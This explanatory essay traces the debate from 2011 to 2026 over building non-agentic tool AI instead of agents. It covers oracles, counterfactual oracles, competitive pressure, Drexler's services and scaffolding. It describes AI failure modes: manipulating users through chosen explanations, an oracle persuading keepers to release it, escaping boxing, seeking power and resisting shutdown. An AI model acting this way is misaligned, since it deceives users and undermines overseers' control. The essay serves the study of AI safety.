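# Should we build non-agentic tool AI instead of AI agents?

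## The 2012 proposal for tool AI and the early debate about oracles

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that computes and displays information or plans and leaves every action to a person. An AI agent, by contrast, chooses and carries out actions to bring about some outcome. A program that draws a route on a map is a tool, and a self-driving car that follows the route is an agent. Since about 2011, researchers have argued over whether developers could avoid the worst dangers of very capable AI by building only tools. The recurring questions are whether a highly capable tool is possible, whether it would stay a tool, whether it could compete with agents, and who would hold developers to the restriction.

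The worry about agents comes from a standard theoretical model of them. In this model, an agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, and it picks the action with the highest expected number. Agents with very different utility functions can pursue the same intermediate steps, called instrumental goals, because staying in operation and gaining resources help with almost any end. A capable agent whose designers got the utility function slightly wrong would therefore have a reason to resist being switched off. Developers often produce agents by reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training that makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

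An oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*. The definition covers only what the system can do to the world, so an oracle may or may not have goals of its own. Much of the early debate was about whether tools and oracles differ in more than name.

### Karnofsky's proposal

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for tools in a long critique of the Singularity Institute. The institute, a research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on "Friendly AI", meaning agents with goals compatible with human welfare. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky (2012) criticized the institute for assuming that advanced AI would be an agent.

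Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. No utility function drives the program, and tricking the user would not serve any goal it has. Karnofsky admitted that one can fit such a function to any program's behaviour after the fact.

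He then described a tool and an agent each as a pair of instructions. A tool calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data, and displays a summary of that action, its likely intermediate results, and other actions that score well. An agent makes the same calculation and executes the action. Whenever programmers can separate these two steps, they can have the program display the result instead of executing the action. For example, IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could just as well have listed its top answers with a score beside each.

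Karnofsky distinguished this idea from the oracles that the institute had discussed. He understood those as either hostile agents locked in a box or agents carefully designed to want to be helpful. A tool in his sense has no desires. It could misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. Researchers could also use such a tool to help with the institute's own problem, by testing a proposed utility function before giving it to any agent.

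A year earlier he had written out the idea as a short program, in an exchange with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and supporter of the institute. The program that Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), in *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, discussed runs as follows:

1. Turn the user's request into a utility function.
2. Take each possible action in turn and predict its outcome from a fixed body of data.
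3. Score the predicted outcome with the utility function.
4. Keep the action with the highest score so far.
5. When no actions remain, report the winner through an interface like that of Google Maps.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction step went beyond what people and computers could already do. He expected programmers to build it by working out how people make predictions and running the same method on better hardware. Tallinn replied that the prediction step was "a rug" with all the potential problems swept under it. He argued that if it could answer any question as well as the best human teams, somebody had to show that answering had no side effects, such as taking over more computers to finish a hard calculation. Karnofsky thought of the step as a mathematical formula that turns data into a forecast, and could not see how it would interfere with the world.

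Tallinn also worried about a "master" program, a few lines of code that could repeatedly query the predictor for which data packets to send across the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then send them. He asked whether adding such a loop would turn the tool into an agent. Karnofsky answered, "Probably though not definitely." That is a large concession about whether a tool would stay a tool, because it makes the system's safety depend on what people connect to it.

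In the 2012 essay Karnofsky took up three objections.

Many people at the institute expected advanced AI to emerge from a program that rewrote its own code, and they expected such a program to be an agent. Karnofsky answered that a tool could go through a set number of rounds of improvement and then stop, leaving a better tool. He also thought that software able to improve itself this way would already be powerful enough to be extremely useful as a tool.

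A system may need more data to score options well, and gathering data is a kind of action. Karnofsky's tool uses only the data it is given. If more data would help, it displays a recommendation to collect it, with the reasons. People review these requests and can relax their review one domain at a time as the results prove sound.

One objection to tool AI is that somebody may build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. Karnofsky agreed that this could happen but thought that anyone that reckless would also ignore any theory of how to make AI friendly. He thought the remedy would be security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents.

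The last answer moves the problem from computer science to law and policing, but Karnofsky did not say who would do the policing. He also told Tallinn that the system would be "enormously dangerous" because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted, including superweapons. Tallinn added that competing groups would want to cut the time their systems spent waiting for human instructions. Gwern Branwen later made a similar economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

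The two men still disagreed strongly at the end. Tallinn gave less than a 10% chance, and probably less than 1%, to a future in which the first general AI is a tool, has no side effects and is never used to build another kind of AI. Karnofsky thought such a future very likely. Both relied on intuition, since neither had data that could settle the question.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, replied later in 2012. He accepted that a planning tool might turn out to be the right thing to build. But he objected that "just make suggestions" describes the design only in English, and that the design looks much less safe once someone tries to specify the calculation behind it.

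He found four parts of Karnofsky's program whose workings nobody had explained:

- a function that grasps what the user wants;
- a model of the world that predicts the consequences of actions;
- a planner that finds good actions without examining every possible one;
- a function that explains the result to the user.

Karnofsky's sketch has no planner and simply runs through all the actions. No computer can do that for an open-ended problem. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route, and when a program skips options, its answer depends on the search method as well as the goal. Yudkowsky's example was Rubik's Cube. Researchers took about thirty years to write a program that solves every position in at most 20 moves, and they did it by studying the puzzle's deep structure and inventing new algorithms. A tool that beats humanity at such problems has to do original research and write its own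 code, which is much more than running a human method of prediction on a faster machine.

Users may also be unable to understand the tool's explanations. Suppose the tool recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer. If the user asks why, the full answer may be a calculation that no person can follow, and biologists may be unable to confirm even that the protein will fold into the predicted shape. After a dozen such answers, the user is accepting recommendations on trust, and the human check that the proposal depends on has become a formality.

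A designer could respond by requiring plans that the user can understand, but the program would then need a standard for choosing among possible explanations. Yudkowsky considered the obvious candidates. If the standard is how good the final outcome is, the program will choose a false explanation whenever it leads the user to a better result. If it is the user's happiness, the program will favour explanations that persuade people to take drugs. If it is the accuracy of the user's resulting beliefs, the program can score well with a self-fulfilling statement. In one reader's example of this last problem, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that death is certain and close. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the forecast correct and eliminates the disease at no cost.

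In each case the program selects its words for their effect on the reader. Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system selects its outputs for the outcomes they cause, so the program is goal-directed even though its display was supposed to replace action. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, made a related point in *Tools versus agents*. Asked to prevent human suffering, a tool might list both killing everyone and curing all diseases, and a person would choose the cure. But if the list contained thousands of complicated plans, the person's choice would depend on how the tool summarised them.

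Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software already works as a tool. A computer reallocates memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its stability control, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the software that needs their approval and overlook the rest. He was right, and this removes one of Karnofsky's reasons for treating the tool as the default form of advanced AI.

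Other parts of the proposal survive. Yudkowsky did not show that a capable planner must be an agent, and he said that no particular failure was certain. A tool that cannot execute its plans still gives people a chance to refuse them, which an agent need not do. The researcher Katja Grace also partly answered the problem of explanations in *Superintelligence 16*, her 2014 notes for a reading group. A program can search for plans and score them by what would happen if the user carried them out, or search for sentences and score them by what would happen once the user heard them. Only scoring sentences this way rewards persuasion. When the program scores plans, an effective plan that the user will reject as appalling still beats a less effective one that sounds attractive. Grace noted that users might still miss some perverse way in which a plan reaches its target, but the scoring would not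 have rewarded hiding it from them. Someone still has to write the explaining function without scoring explanations by their effects.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky did not settle whether people could see inside such a system. In the discussion that followed, Karnofsky wrote that ordinary software developers had repeatedly built interfaces that let people understand a program's output. Yudkowsky pointed to the 107 algorithms blended in the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Karnofsky guessed that the entry's makers had good tools for seeing why it recommended what it did, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had checked.

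Karnofsky later moved towards his critics. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once considered the difference between tools and agents a strong candidate for why AI experts ignored the institute's warnings. He gave that up when he found that most of them had no worked-out reason. He gave his technical reason for doubting tools themselves in the longer personal document that the post summarises, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He now thought that reinforcement learning might make an effective agent much easier and faster to build than an effective tool. He also thought that reinforcement learning and deep learning, the training of large neural networks, together made the transparency he had counted on extremely hard to get. He still saw some potential in the tool approach, but he saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

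### Bostrom's four types and the early work on oracles

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the debate a common vocabulary. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue aims that may be long-term. A tool is "a system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour".

These types overlap. According to Grace's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 15*, an oracle can be a tool without goals or a rational agent that can only answer questions. Each type can also more or less imitate the others. For example, an operator who repeatedly asks an oracle what to do and obeys has created something close to a sovereign. Because the types can all do much the same things in the long run, Bostrom compared them by the control methods that suit them. He thought a genie was riskier than an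 oracle, because anyone prepared to confine a genie would do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints. But he declined to rank all the types by safety. Even an oracle that works perfectly gives great power to whoever asks the questions.

He worried that a tool able to solve problems that people can't would have to search an enormous space of possible solutions, which could go wrong in two ways. The search might return a solution that meets the stated criterion in a way nobody intended, and a user could carry it out without noticing. The search process might also become sophisticated enough to plan its own work, and could then adopt getting more computing power as an instrumental goal. The system would then behave like an agent, even though nobody had designed it as one or taken the precautions that designers of agents would take.

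Grace questioned whether every powerful tool must work this way. A program that hears what its user plans to do and describes the main consequences is searching in a loose sense, because it picks an unusually apt description from a vast number of possible ones. But it picks the description for its accuracy, not its effect on the world. It might not even compare candidates, and might simply transform its input into an output. Bostrom's argument is much stronger for tools that look for plans than for tools that describe or predict, and the later proposals for non-agentic AI build on that difference.

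The main technical study of oracles had come out before the book. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an AI that acts on the world only through its answers, and found considerable problems in controlling even this kind of system. They considered physically isolating the machine ("boxing"), the chance that an oracle would talk its keepers into letting it out, and which questions are safe to ask. They also discussed utility indifference, a way of adjusting a system's utility function so that the system gains nothing by making a chosen event more or less likely. Karnofsky complained that they had assumed a boxed agent from the start. That was fair for his purposes, but one of the problems they raised, the influence of an answer on the people who read it, also affects systems without goals.

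### Forecasts that cause what they predict

A self-fulfilling prediction is a forecast that comes true because someone announced it. A system could come to make such forecasts without anyone intending it. Suppose a predictor, a system trained to give the probability of statements or events, publishes the chance of a run on a bank. If the published figure is low, or nobody reads it, the chance of a run is 5%. If the predictor forecasts a run, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99%.

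The developers grade the predictor by log loss, a standard penalty for forecasts. A predictor that announces probability *p* pays −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not, so a confident forecast costs little when right and a great deal when wrong. If the true chance is *q*, the expected penalty is

−*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*).

If the predictor announces a 5% chance of a bank run, the true chance stays at 5% and the expected penalty is about 0.20. If it announces 99%, the true chance rises to 99% and the expected penalty falls to about 0.06. Both forecasts are accurate once published, but the second scores better because a near-certain event is easier to predict than an uncertain one. If developers keep whichever version of the predictor has the best record on real events, they will tend to keep the version that causes bank runs.

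This incentive requires only that published forecasts affect the events later used to grade them. The predictor does not have to wish the bank harm or understand banks. Karnofsky's insistence on a fixed set of data matters here because a predictor trained only on old records does not have this incentive, since its forecasts cannot change the past. The incentive returns once developers choose between versions by their live results.

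Armstrong's remedy was the counterfactual oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, described as choosing its answer as if nobody would ever read it. In the bank example, the oracle would write down its forecast, and a random device that the forecast cannot influence would then erase it, say, one time in a hundred. If the device erases the forecast, no person sees it, and an automatic system scores it once the outcome is known. Otherwise, people read and use the forecast, and the oracle receives a fixed score whatever happens.

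Only unread forecasts now count, and in the unread cases the chance of a run is always 5%.

| Forecast | Chance of a run if people read it | Expected log loss if people read it | Expected log loss if nobody reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 4.38 |

Forecasting a run used to carry the smaller expected penalty, but now it carries a very large one. A forecast of 5% has the lowest expected penalty of all, because expected log loss is lowest when the forecast equals the true chance. The rarity of erasures doesn't change this ranking, because it shrinks every expected penalty by the same factor.

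This design can make the oracle less useful. A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so the prediction may not hold once people do. A forecast that a dam will probably fail if nobody gets a warning is still what engineers need, even though their repairs then prevent the failure. But if an investor asks for next month's share price, and thousands of others read and trade on the same forecast, their trading may make it wrong.

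The method also needs questions that a machine can grade on its own. It therefore suits share prices and bank runs better than proposals for a new drug, which someone would have to read and test in a trial. The device will also sometimes erase an answer that people badly needed. Bengio's later Scientist AI is designed to remove the same incentive through the way its predictor is trained.

For questions that do not fit these conditions, Armstrong and O'Rorke offered the low-bandwidth oracle, which limits how much information an answer can carry. If the oracle may only pick one option from a short list that people wrote in advance, it has little room to manipulate anyone. It also cannot propose anything its users have not already thought of.

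## Would agents outcompete tools? The arguments of 2016 to 2023

In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen built a broader case on Tallinn's worry about competition. Gwern argued that agents would win customers because nobody has to approve each of their steps. He also argued that agents would be more intelligent, so even a buyer who wanted only good predictions would prefer one. These claims need separate answers, since agents could win customers without being more intelligent.

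### Human review as a bottleneck

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about processes with several steps. If a step takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. The steps that nobody has sped up soon account for nearly all the time.

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, 50 for analysis and 50 for a person to review the result. Software that does the analysis 100 times faster cuts the total to 50.5 minutes, which only about doubles the speed. Even instant analysis would leave the 50 minutes of review. With the same software and no review, the job takes half a minute, 200 times faster than at the start.

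| Speed of the analysis | Minutes with review | Minutes without review | Speed-up from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As at the start | 100 | 50 | 2 times |
| 10 times faster | 55 | 5 | 11 times |
| 100 times faster | 50.5 | 0.5 | 101 times |

The better the tool becomes, the more its owner gains by turning it into an agent. Gwern thought owners might even accept an agent that was worse than the tool in other ways. A company can hire more reviewers to work in parallel, but it still pays for 50 minutes of someone's time on every job. Sometimes there are not enough people to hire. According to Gwern, the US Air Force struggled to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones.

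Reviewers can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, Gwern wrote, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. This is easy to see in chess because every game ends with a clear result. A hospital gets no result that clear, so it could drop its reviewers too early or keep them long after they stop helping.

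Gwern accepted that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the change, but held that "the pressure will always be there". His own example of aviation shows that regulation can have a large effect. He doubted that human pilots still make airliners safer on balance, yet regulators require two of them in the cockpit.

A tool's own advice could also lead its owner to build an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong considered a tool asked to find the best plan for reaching a goal with the resources its owner controls. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable thing the owner has. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. The plan might be so complicated that nobody notices this side effect. Or it might simply get people to consult the tool often and always follow its advice.

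One reader objected that a request to make a million paperclips and then stop gives no reason to create an agent that never stops. Armstrong answered that even if a tool halts after suggesting one plan, that plan can still create an agent. He said he had shown this only for a toy case, and that working out how far it applies to real systems would take much longer. Like Bostrom's worry about search, the argument applies to tools that look for plans, not to those that only predict.

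### Whether agents learn better

Gwern's argument about intelligence is that learning is a series of decisions, so a program gets better results if it can choose which parts of its input to study, how long to keep computing, which examples to learn from and which experiments to run.

Suppose a program has to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Each test shows only whether the material fails at one temperature. The program needs on the order of 1,000 tests if the temperatures are random. If it chooses each temperature itself, it can halve the remaining range with each test, so ten are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, for an error of ε, the number of tests falls from about 1/ε to about log(1/ε). Gwern cited results of this kind for simple problems.

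Gwern's best-known practical example was AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict moves from records of human games, then reached superhuman strength by playing against itself. Programs that learn only from human games can fail badly against moves so poor that no human would play them, because the records contain nothing similar. Gwern conceded that systems that make their own choices are harder to build and can need much more computation to train, but he expected them to outperform tools as problems got harder and computers got more powerful.

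Gwern used the word "action" broadly enough to include attention, a mechanism that lets a neural network concentrate on the relevant parts of its input. But a program that uses attention to label photographs still leaves every decision to a person. Engineers can also have one program choose the training data and run the experiments, then release a finished predictor that does neither. Gwern showed that choice improves learning, but this does not mean that the finished product has to act in the world.

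Gwern doubted that anyone could keep tools and agents apart. His example was Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a harmless tool. He wrote that Google doubtless tests different versions on its users and keeps those that increase use. Drivers follow the directions and so change the traffic. Taken as a whole, the service behaves like an agent with a hidden reward.

YouTube replaced a system that predicted the next video with one that used reinforcement learning. The lead researcher said in a 2019 talk that the change was the site's largest launch improvement in two years, and that the new system could "lead the users toward a different state". The commercial gain came from choosing recommendations for their effect on people, which is what supporters of tool AI want to avoid.

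Gwern also gave what he called a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can decide to do nothing except answer questions, so it can do anything a tool can. If *T* is the set of strategies open to a tool, *A* is the larger set open to an agent, and *V* measures performance, then

max *V* over *A* ≥ max *V* over *T*.

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible strategies, and developers may not find the best one. Gwern noted that the agent needs enough data to learn in which cases acting is useless, and enough time to make up for what it loses by exploring.

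The proof also leaves out safety and cost. Suppose a tool does work worth $100 and an agent does work worth $110, but the agent has a 1% chance of causing $5,000 of damage. The expected damage is $50, so the agent is worth only $60. But if strangers bear the damage, a company choosing between the two still compares $110 with $100 and picks the agent. Whether tools can compete therefore depends partly on who pays for accidents, which lawmakers can change.

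### Barak's forklift

By 2023, language models offered a test of the claim about learning. They are trained mostly by predicting the next piece of text in a large fixed collection. *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (Barak, 2023) compared such a model to a forklift. An ordinary person driving a forklift can lift more than a champion strongwoman, so strength can belong to the combination of person and machine. Barak argued that any agent, human or artificial, can likewise use the intelligence of a predictor that is not itself an agent.

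Barak replied to a question about Gwern's essay that 99.9% of the computation used to make a chatbot such as GPT-3.5 had gone into training the predictor. Only a small amount of further training turned it into a chatbot. Training on this scale takes trillions of small adjustments, too many for the model to try an action and wait for a reward before each one.

This was good evidence against Gwern's claim that the most intelligent systems would have to learn by acting. It did not address the economic argument, as Barak agreed. He did not claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits, or deny that people could build useful agents on top of predictors. One reader replied that turning a predictor into an agent was very easy and that competition would push people to do it.

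The share of computation is also a poor measure of danger, because the thin layer on top can determine what the system uses its knowledge for. Companies have since devoted a much larger share of their computation to reinforcement learning, so the 99.9% figure is out of date. Barak concluded only that if many agents can draw on the same predictor, a world of competing agents is more likely than one dominant agent, though it might be no safer.

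### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019), an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether advanced AI would be a single system. He described a model he called Comprehensive AI Services, a large collection of AI services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or checking a design.

In this model, AI also automates research and development. Some systems find better algorithms, and others use those algorithms to build applications for people to use. The technology can improve faster and faster even though no single system rewrites itself. Because one of the services is to develop new ones, the collection can eventually cover any task a general agent could do. Agents are optional products that somebody orders for a particular job.

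Drexler worked through the example of engineering design. One component talks with the client, and another turns the client's wishes into a technical specification. Others propose designs, simulate them and score the results. No component has the task of improving itself or optimising the state of the world. The client's involvement is useful because the work is meant to find out what the client wants and provide it.

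Drexler answered the worry about bottlenecks by distinguishing between taking part in a process, guiding it and monitoring it. People who take part can slow the process down, but those who set objectives or watch for danger can work outside the loop without delaying it. He agreed that speed will favour AI control in missile guidance and financial trading, but he expected leaders to keep making high-level strategic decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also give them several excellent options to choose from. A strategy chosen slowly can still allow for a quick response. For example, US planners have revised nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for rapid counterstrikes.

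These answers work well for basic research and grand strategy. But Drexler expressly excluded applications that act on the world from his argument that oversight need not slow research. Much ordinary paid work, such as settling insurance claims or repairing software, involves such applications, so Gwern's arithmetic applies to it in full.

Competition could also make tools harmful. Drexler recommended scoring advice by what would happen if the client followed it, as Katja Grace had described. But he warned that developers who compete for customers may still end up selling advice that appeals to people even though it harms them.

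The main objection to Drexler's model is that an integrated agent would outperform a collection of services. Bostrom had already argued in *Superintelligence* that writing special software for every job in a modern economy would be infeasible, and that some of the jobs would change before the work was finished. Software that learns new tasks by itself would have a great advantage. A single agent can also keep the whole situation in view and react without passing information between components. An owner who just wants a machine to earn money may not want to manage a set of services.

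Drexler replied that services for developing and coordinating other services provide the same flexibility. A general agent would need all those abilities too, and packing them into one program hides the complexity without removing it. Engineers can test separate components more easily, and can have independent ones check each other's work.

This answers the charge that services could not cover every task, but not that they would be slower or more expensive. Language models then gave the critics some support, because a single model could translate, write programs and plan. In 2023 Drexler accepted that this had significantly weakened his argument about complexity, and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. Even in 2019 he had expected general agents to appear "unless actively prevented", and he saw no sharp line between safe services and unsafe agents.

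Drexler has since moved further from tools. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) describes intelligence as a resource that people can organise. In his scheme, competing models propose plans, people choose among them with AI advice, and specialised systems carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets while other systems monitor the results. He argues that an assignment with a limited scope and budget gives a system no reason to seek power. He sees the products that companies call "agentic" as a step in this direction, because they mostly organise work on particular tasks.

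Many of these specialised systems carry out actions, which makes them agents. Drexler now defends limited agents under human direction. *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, 2026) also suggests that general AI may arrive as societies of agents instead of one mind. A collection of systems could therefore outcompete a single agent, but that wouldn't show that tools outcompete agents.

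### Carlsmith's estimate

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, put a number on these incentives in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He considered systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as research or strategy, make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand what gaining power would let them do. He gave three reasons to expect people to build them:

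- Many valuable tasks seem to need a system that plans and acts.
- The available training techniques may produce such systems more easily than they produce equally capable tools.
- Planning may appear as a by-product of sophistication, even if nobody asks for it. A model that learns to predict what planners write may learn to plan.

Carlsmith gave a 65% probability to these systems becoming possible and affordable by 2070. If they did, he thought there was an 80% chance of strong incentives to build and deploy them, which makes the chance of both about 52%. These figures are one person's careful judgement, and they don't cover whether a law could hold developers back despite the incentives. The third reason differs from the other two because it could prevent even developers who wanted to build a tool from succeeding.

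### Whether competence implies goals

Yudkowsky and others argued more generally that very capable systems will look like agents. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each trade it likes. If it starts with A, it pays to swap A for C, C for B and B for A, and ends up with A again, three dollars poorer. They argued that a competent system would avoid such waste, so its behaviour must look like maximising the expected value of a utility function. And maximisers of most utility functions have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

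Part of the mathematics behind this is a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a system's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value is always higher for the gamble the system prefers. One condition, completeness, means that, given any two options, the system either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Another, transitivity, rules out circular preferences like those above.

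Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the *Value Learning* sequence (2018) that any behaviour fits some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which the robot twitches at each moment, and 0 to every other history. Yet the robot has no use for money or power. Karnofsky had made much the same point in passing about Google Maps.

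Shah's point shows that the theorem alone can't be used to predict dangerous goals. The prediction also requires assuming that the utility function concerns things like wealth or the state of the world, and the theorem gives no reason to assume that. Shah did not conclude that advanced AI would lack goals. People may build goal-directed systems because they are useful, but this is again an economic argument.

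In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem proves that a system must either act as an expected utility maximiser or risk choosing something worse than another option it could have had. Advocates had claimed that such theorems exist, but the ones they cite either don't cover such losses or assume completeness from the start.

A system can avoid waste without having a complete set of preferences. Suppose it has no preference between a holiday in Rome and a new piano, and a $10 discount on the holiday would not change that. This is a gap in its preferences, because if it were exactly indifferent, it would prefer the discounted holiday to the piano. The system might trade the discounted holiday for the piano, and then the piano for the holiday at full price, losing $10 for nothing. It can avoid this loss by never choosing an option that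 is worse than one it has already turned down. It then keeps the piano, and the gap in its preferences remains. This rule narrows the system's choices as it turns down more options, so after many trades it may act more like an ordinary maximiser.

In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made a separate claim that does not rely on a theorem. He said that a system wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. A blender does not want to blend apples in this sense, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start to speak of its goals.

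Soares thought that the ability to complete long tasks was nearly the same thing as this kind of wanting, because long tasks are full of surprises and a system that drifted towards a new target after each one would never finish. He also said, while acknowledging that he argued for it less, that the system may not want what its developers trained it to want. Similarly, evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans invented birth control. A system with the wrong target would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle to reaching that target.

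The claim about long tasks is plausible, but it doesn't follow that an AI's wants must last beyond the task or override everything else. One reviewer of the essay pointed out that an AI could also want to act with integrity, and that this could take priority whenever it conflicted with finishing the task. The reviewer added that people could stay in the loop and decline to build systems that finish long tasks alone.

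A person can also supply the persistence. An engineer might spend three years building a bridge with a predictor that only answers questions, and ask it a new one whenever something goes wrong. No plan written in advance covers every surprise, so the engineer has to keep going back to the predictor. A rival who lets an agent deal with the surprises saves that time.

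## How language models became agents, and the calls to stop, 2019 to 2026

Predictors that an engineer could consult in this way began to appear around 2020, when language models became good enough to write passable essays and computer programs. Such a model only continues text. It looked much more like a tool than the agents of the earlier theory did, and some researchers began to hope again that people could have very capable AI without building agents.

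### Pretraining and the simulator view

Developers create a language model by pretraining it on an enormous body of text to predict each word, or fragment of a word, from the words before it. They adjust the model's billions of internal numbers so that the correct next word or fragment gets a higher probability. Because the text is fixed, this training doesn't reward self-fulfilling predictions. To write something new, a program repeatedly runs the model to predict the next fragment and adds that fragment to the text.

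Much of the training text records people pursuing goals, so a good predictor has to predict what such people would write next. Supporters of the "simulators" view distinguish the model from the characters in its text. In a story about a smuggler and a customs officer, one model writes the plans of both, and it can as readily write an ending in which either fails. Supporters compare the model to the laws of physics, which apply to everything, whether or not it has goals. A character can have goals even if the model has none, and the character disappears when the scene changes. Bostrom's categories of oracle, genie and sovereign fit such a system badly, because it can imitate any of them depending on the prompt, the text that a user gives it to continue.

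This describes a purely pretrained model well, but it is only limited reassurance. A model that accurately predicts what a skilled planner would write produces a skilled plan, and the plan works just as well for whoever carries it out as if the model had been pursuing the goal itself.

### Asking a predictor for research

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes how people might get a predictor to do difficult work without giving it goals. In their account, the prompt is evidence from which the model infers what kind of world would contain a document with that opening, then predicts the rest. The user therefore has to find an opening that only useful text would plausibly follow.

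When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), it wrote that no single solution existed. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, it wrote a report that claimed to contain the full solution. Neither answer shows the best it could do, because the model was predicting what such a document would say.

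A predictor also forecasts observations, which can differ from the facts behind them. Suppose it learns from a camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. The picture looks the same if a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing it in front of the lens. Someone who used such a predictor to find actions that lead to pictures of happy people might get staged pictures. Hubinger and colleagues therefore wanted to use predictors to forecast the results of human research rather than to choose actions directly.

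The main hazard in their plan is that the model may predict the output of another AI. Suppose a user asks for this year's complete solution to a problem that has defeated everyone. The predictor might give a 1 in 10,000 chance that human researchers publish one this year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that some unannounced AI produces one. Given that the solution exists, the probability that an AI wrote it is

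0.001 / (0.001 + 0.0001) ≈ 91%.

The predictor would then write what it predicts that AI would write. If it predicts a hostile AI, the answer could contain a harmful plan that looks like a solution. A human author is less plausible when the requested work is more impressive, so the hazard grows with the value of the work.

Hubinger and colleagues recommended asking a model to predict what people would write in a world without advanced AI. They considered it highly unsafe to have a model predict itself or another AI, as it does when it continues a dialogue after the label "AI:". Companies built their chatbots in much this way. The plan aimed only at human-level and slightly superhuman work, because a prediction of what people would write cannot go far beyond what they could plausibly write.

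### Microscope AI

Chris Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of neural networks, had proposed a way to use a model without using its output. Evan Hubinger described his understanding of the idea, called microscope AI, in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019). Researchers train a predictor on a large body of data, look inside it to find out what it has learned, and use those findings to decide what to do. With Google Translate, for example, they would study the model's internals to see what it has learned about two languages, rather than type in a sentence and read the translation.

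This avoids Yudkowsky's problem of how a tool should choose its explanations, because the model never has to write one. But people have to understand the network. Olah thought they could eventually turn a network into readable code, though the code might be as long as the core of the Linux operating system. He had found that a more capable image-recognition network was easier to understand than a weaker one. He expected this trend to continue up to roughly human level, after which the network's concepts would become alien to people. The method could therefore get harder when the network has learned something that people don't know.

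Olah mostly agreed with Gwern that agents would outcompete microscopes, but he saw "no universal law" that forces people to build agents. He thought developers might stick with microscopes for some time if they had very good tools for interpreting neural networks and the leading group was far ahead of its nearest competitor.

### Scaffolding

Programmers turned predictors into agents by writing scaffolding, which is ordinary code that repeatedly calls a model, feeds it observations and acts on its outputs. Tallinn had described such a program to Karnofsky in 2011. People experimented with scaffolding soon after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and it became popular in 2023.

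Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to find out why the site charges some customers twice. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. **Observe.** The scaffolding sends the model the owner's request, a list of commands it can use and a record of everything done so far.
2. **Decide.** The model continues the text with the command that a competent engineer would probably give next, which is to run the payment tests.
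3. **Act.** The scaffolding runs the tests and adds the results to the record.

The scaffolding then calls the model again. The record now contains a failed test, so the model's likely next command is to open the faulty file. The loop continues until the model writes that the job is done. In each call the model only predicts text, but the model and the scaffolding together are an agent.

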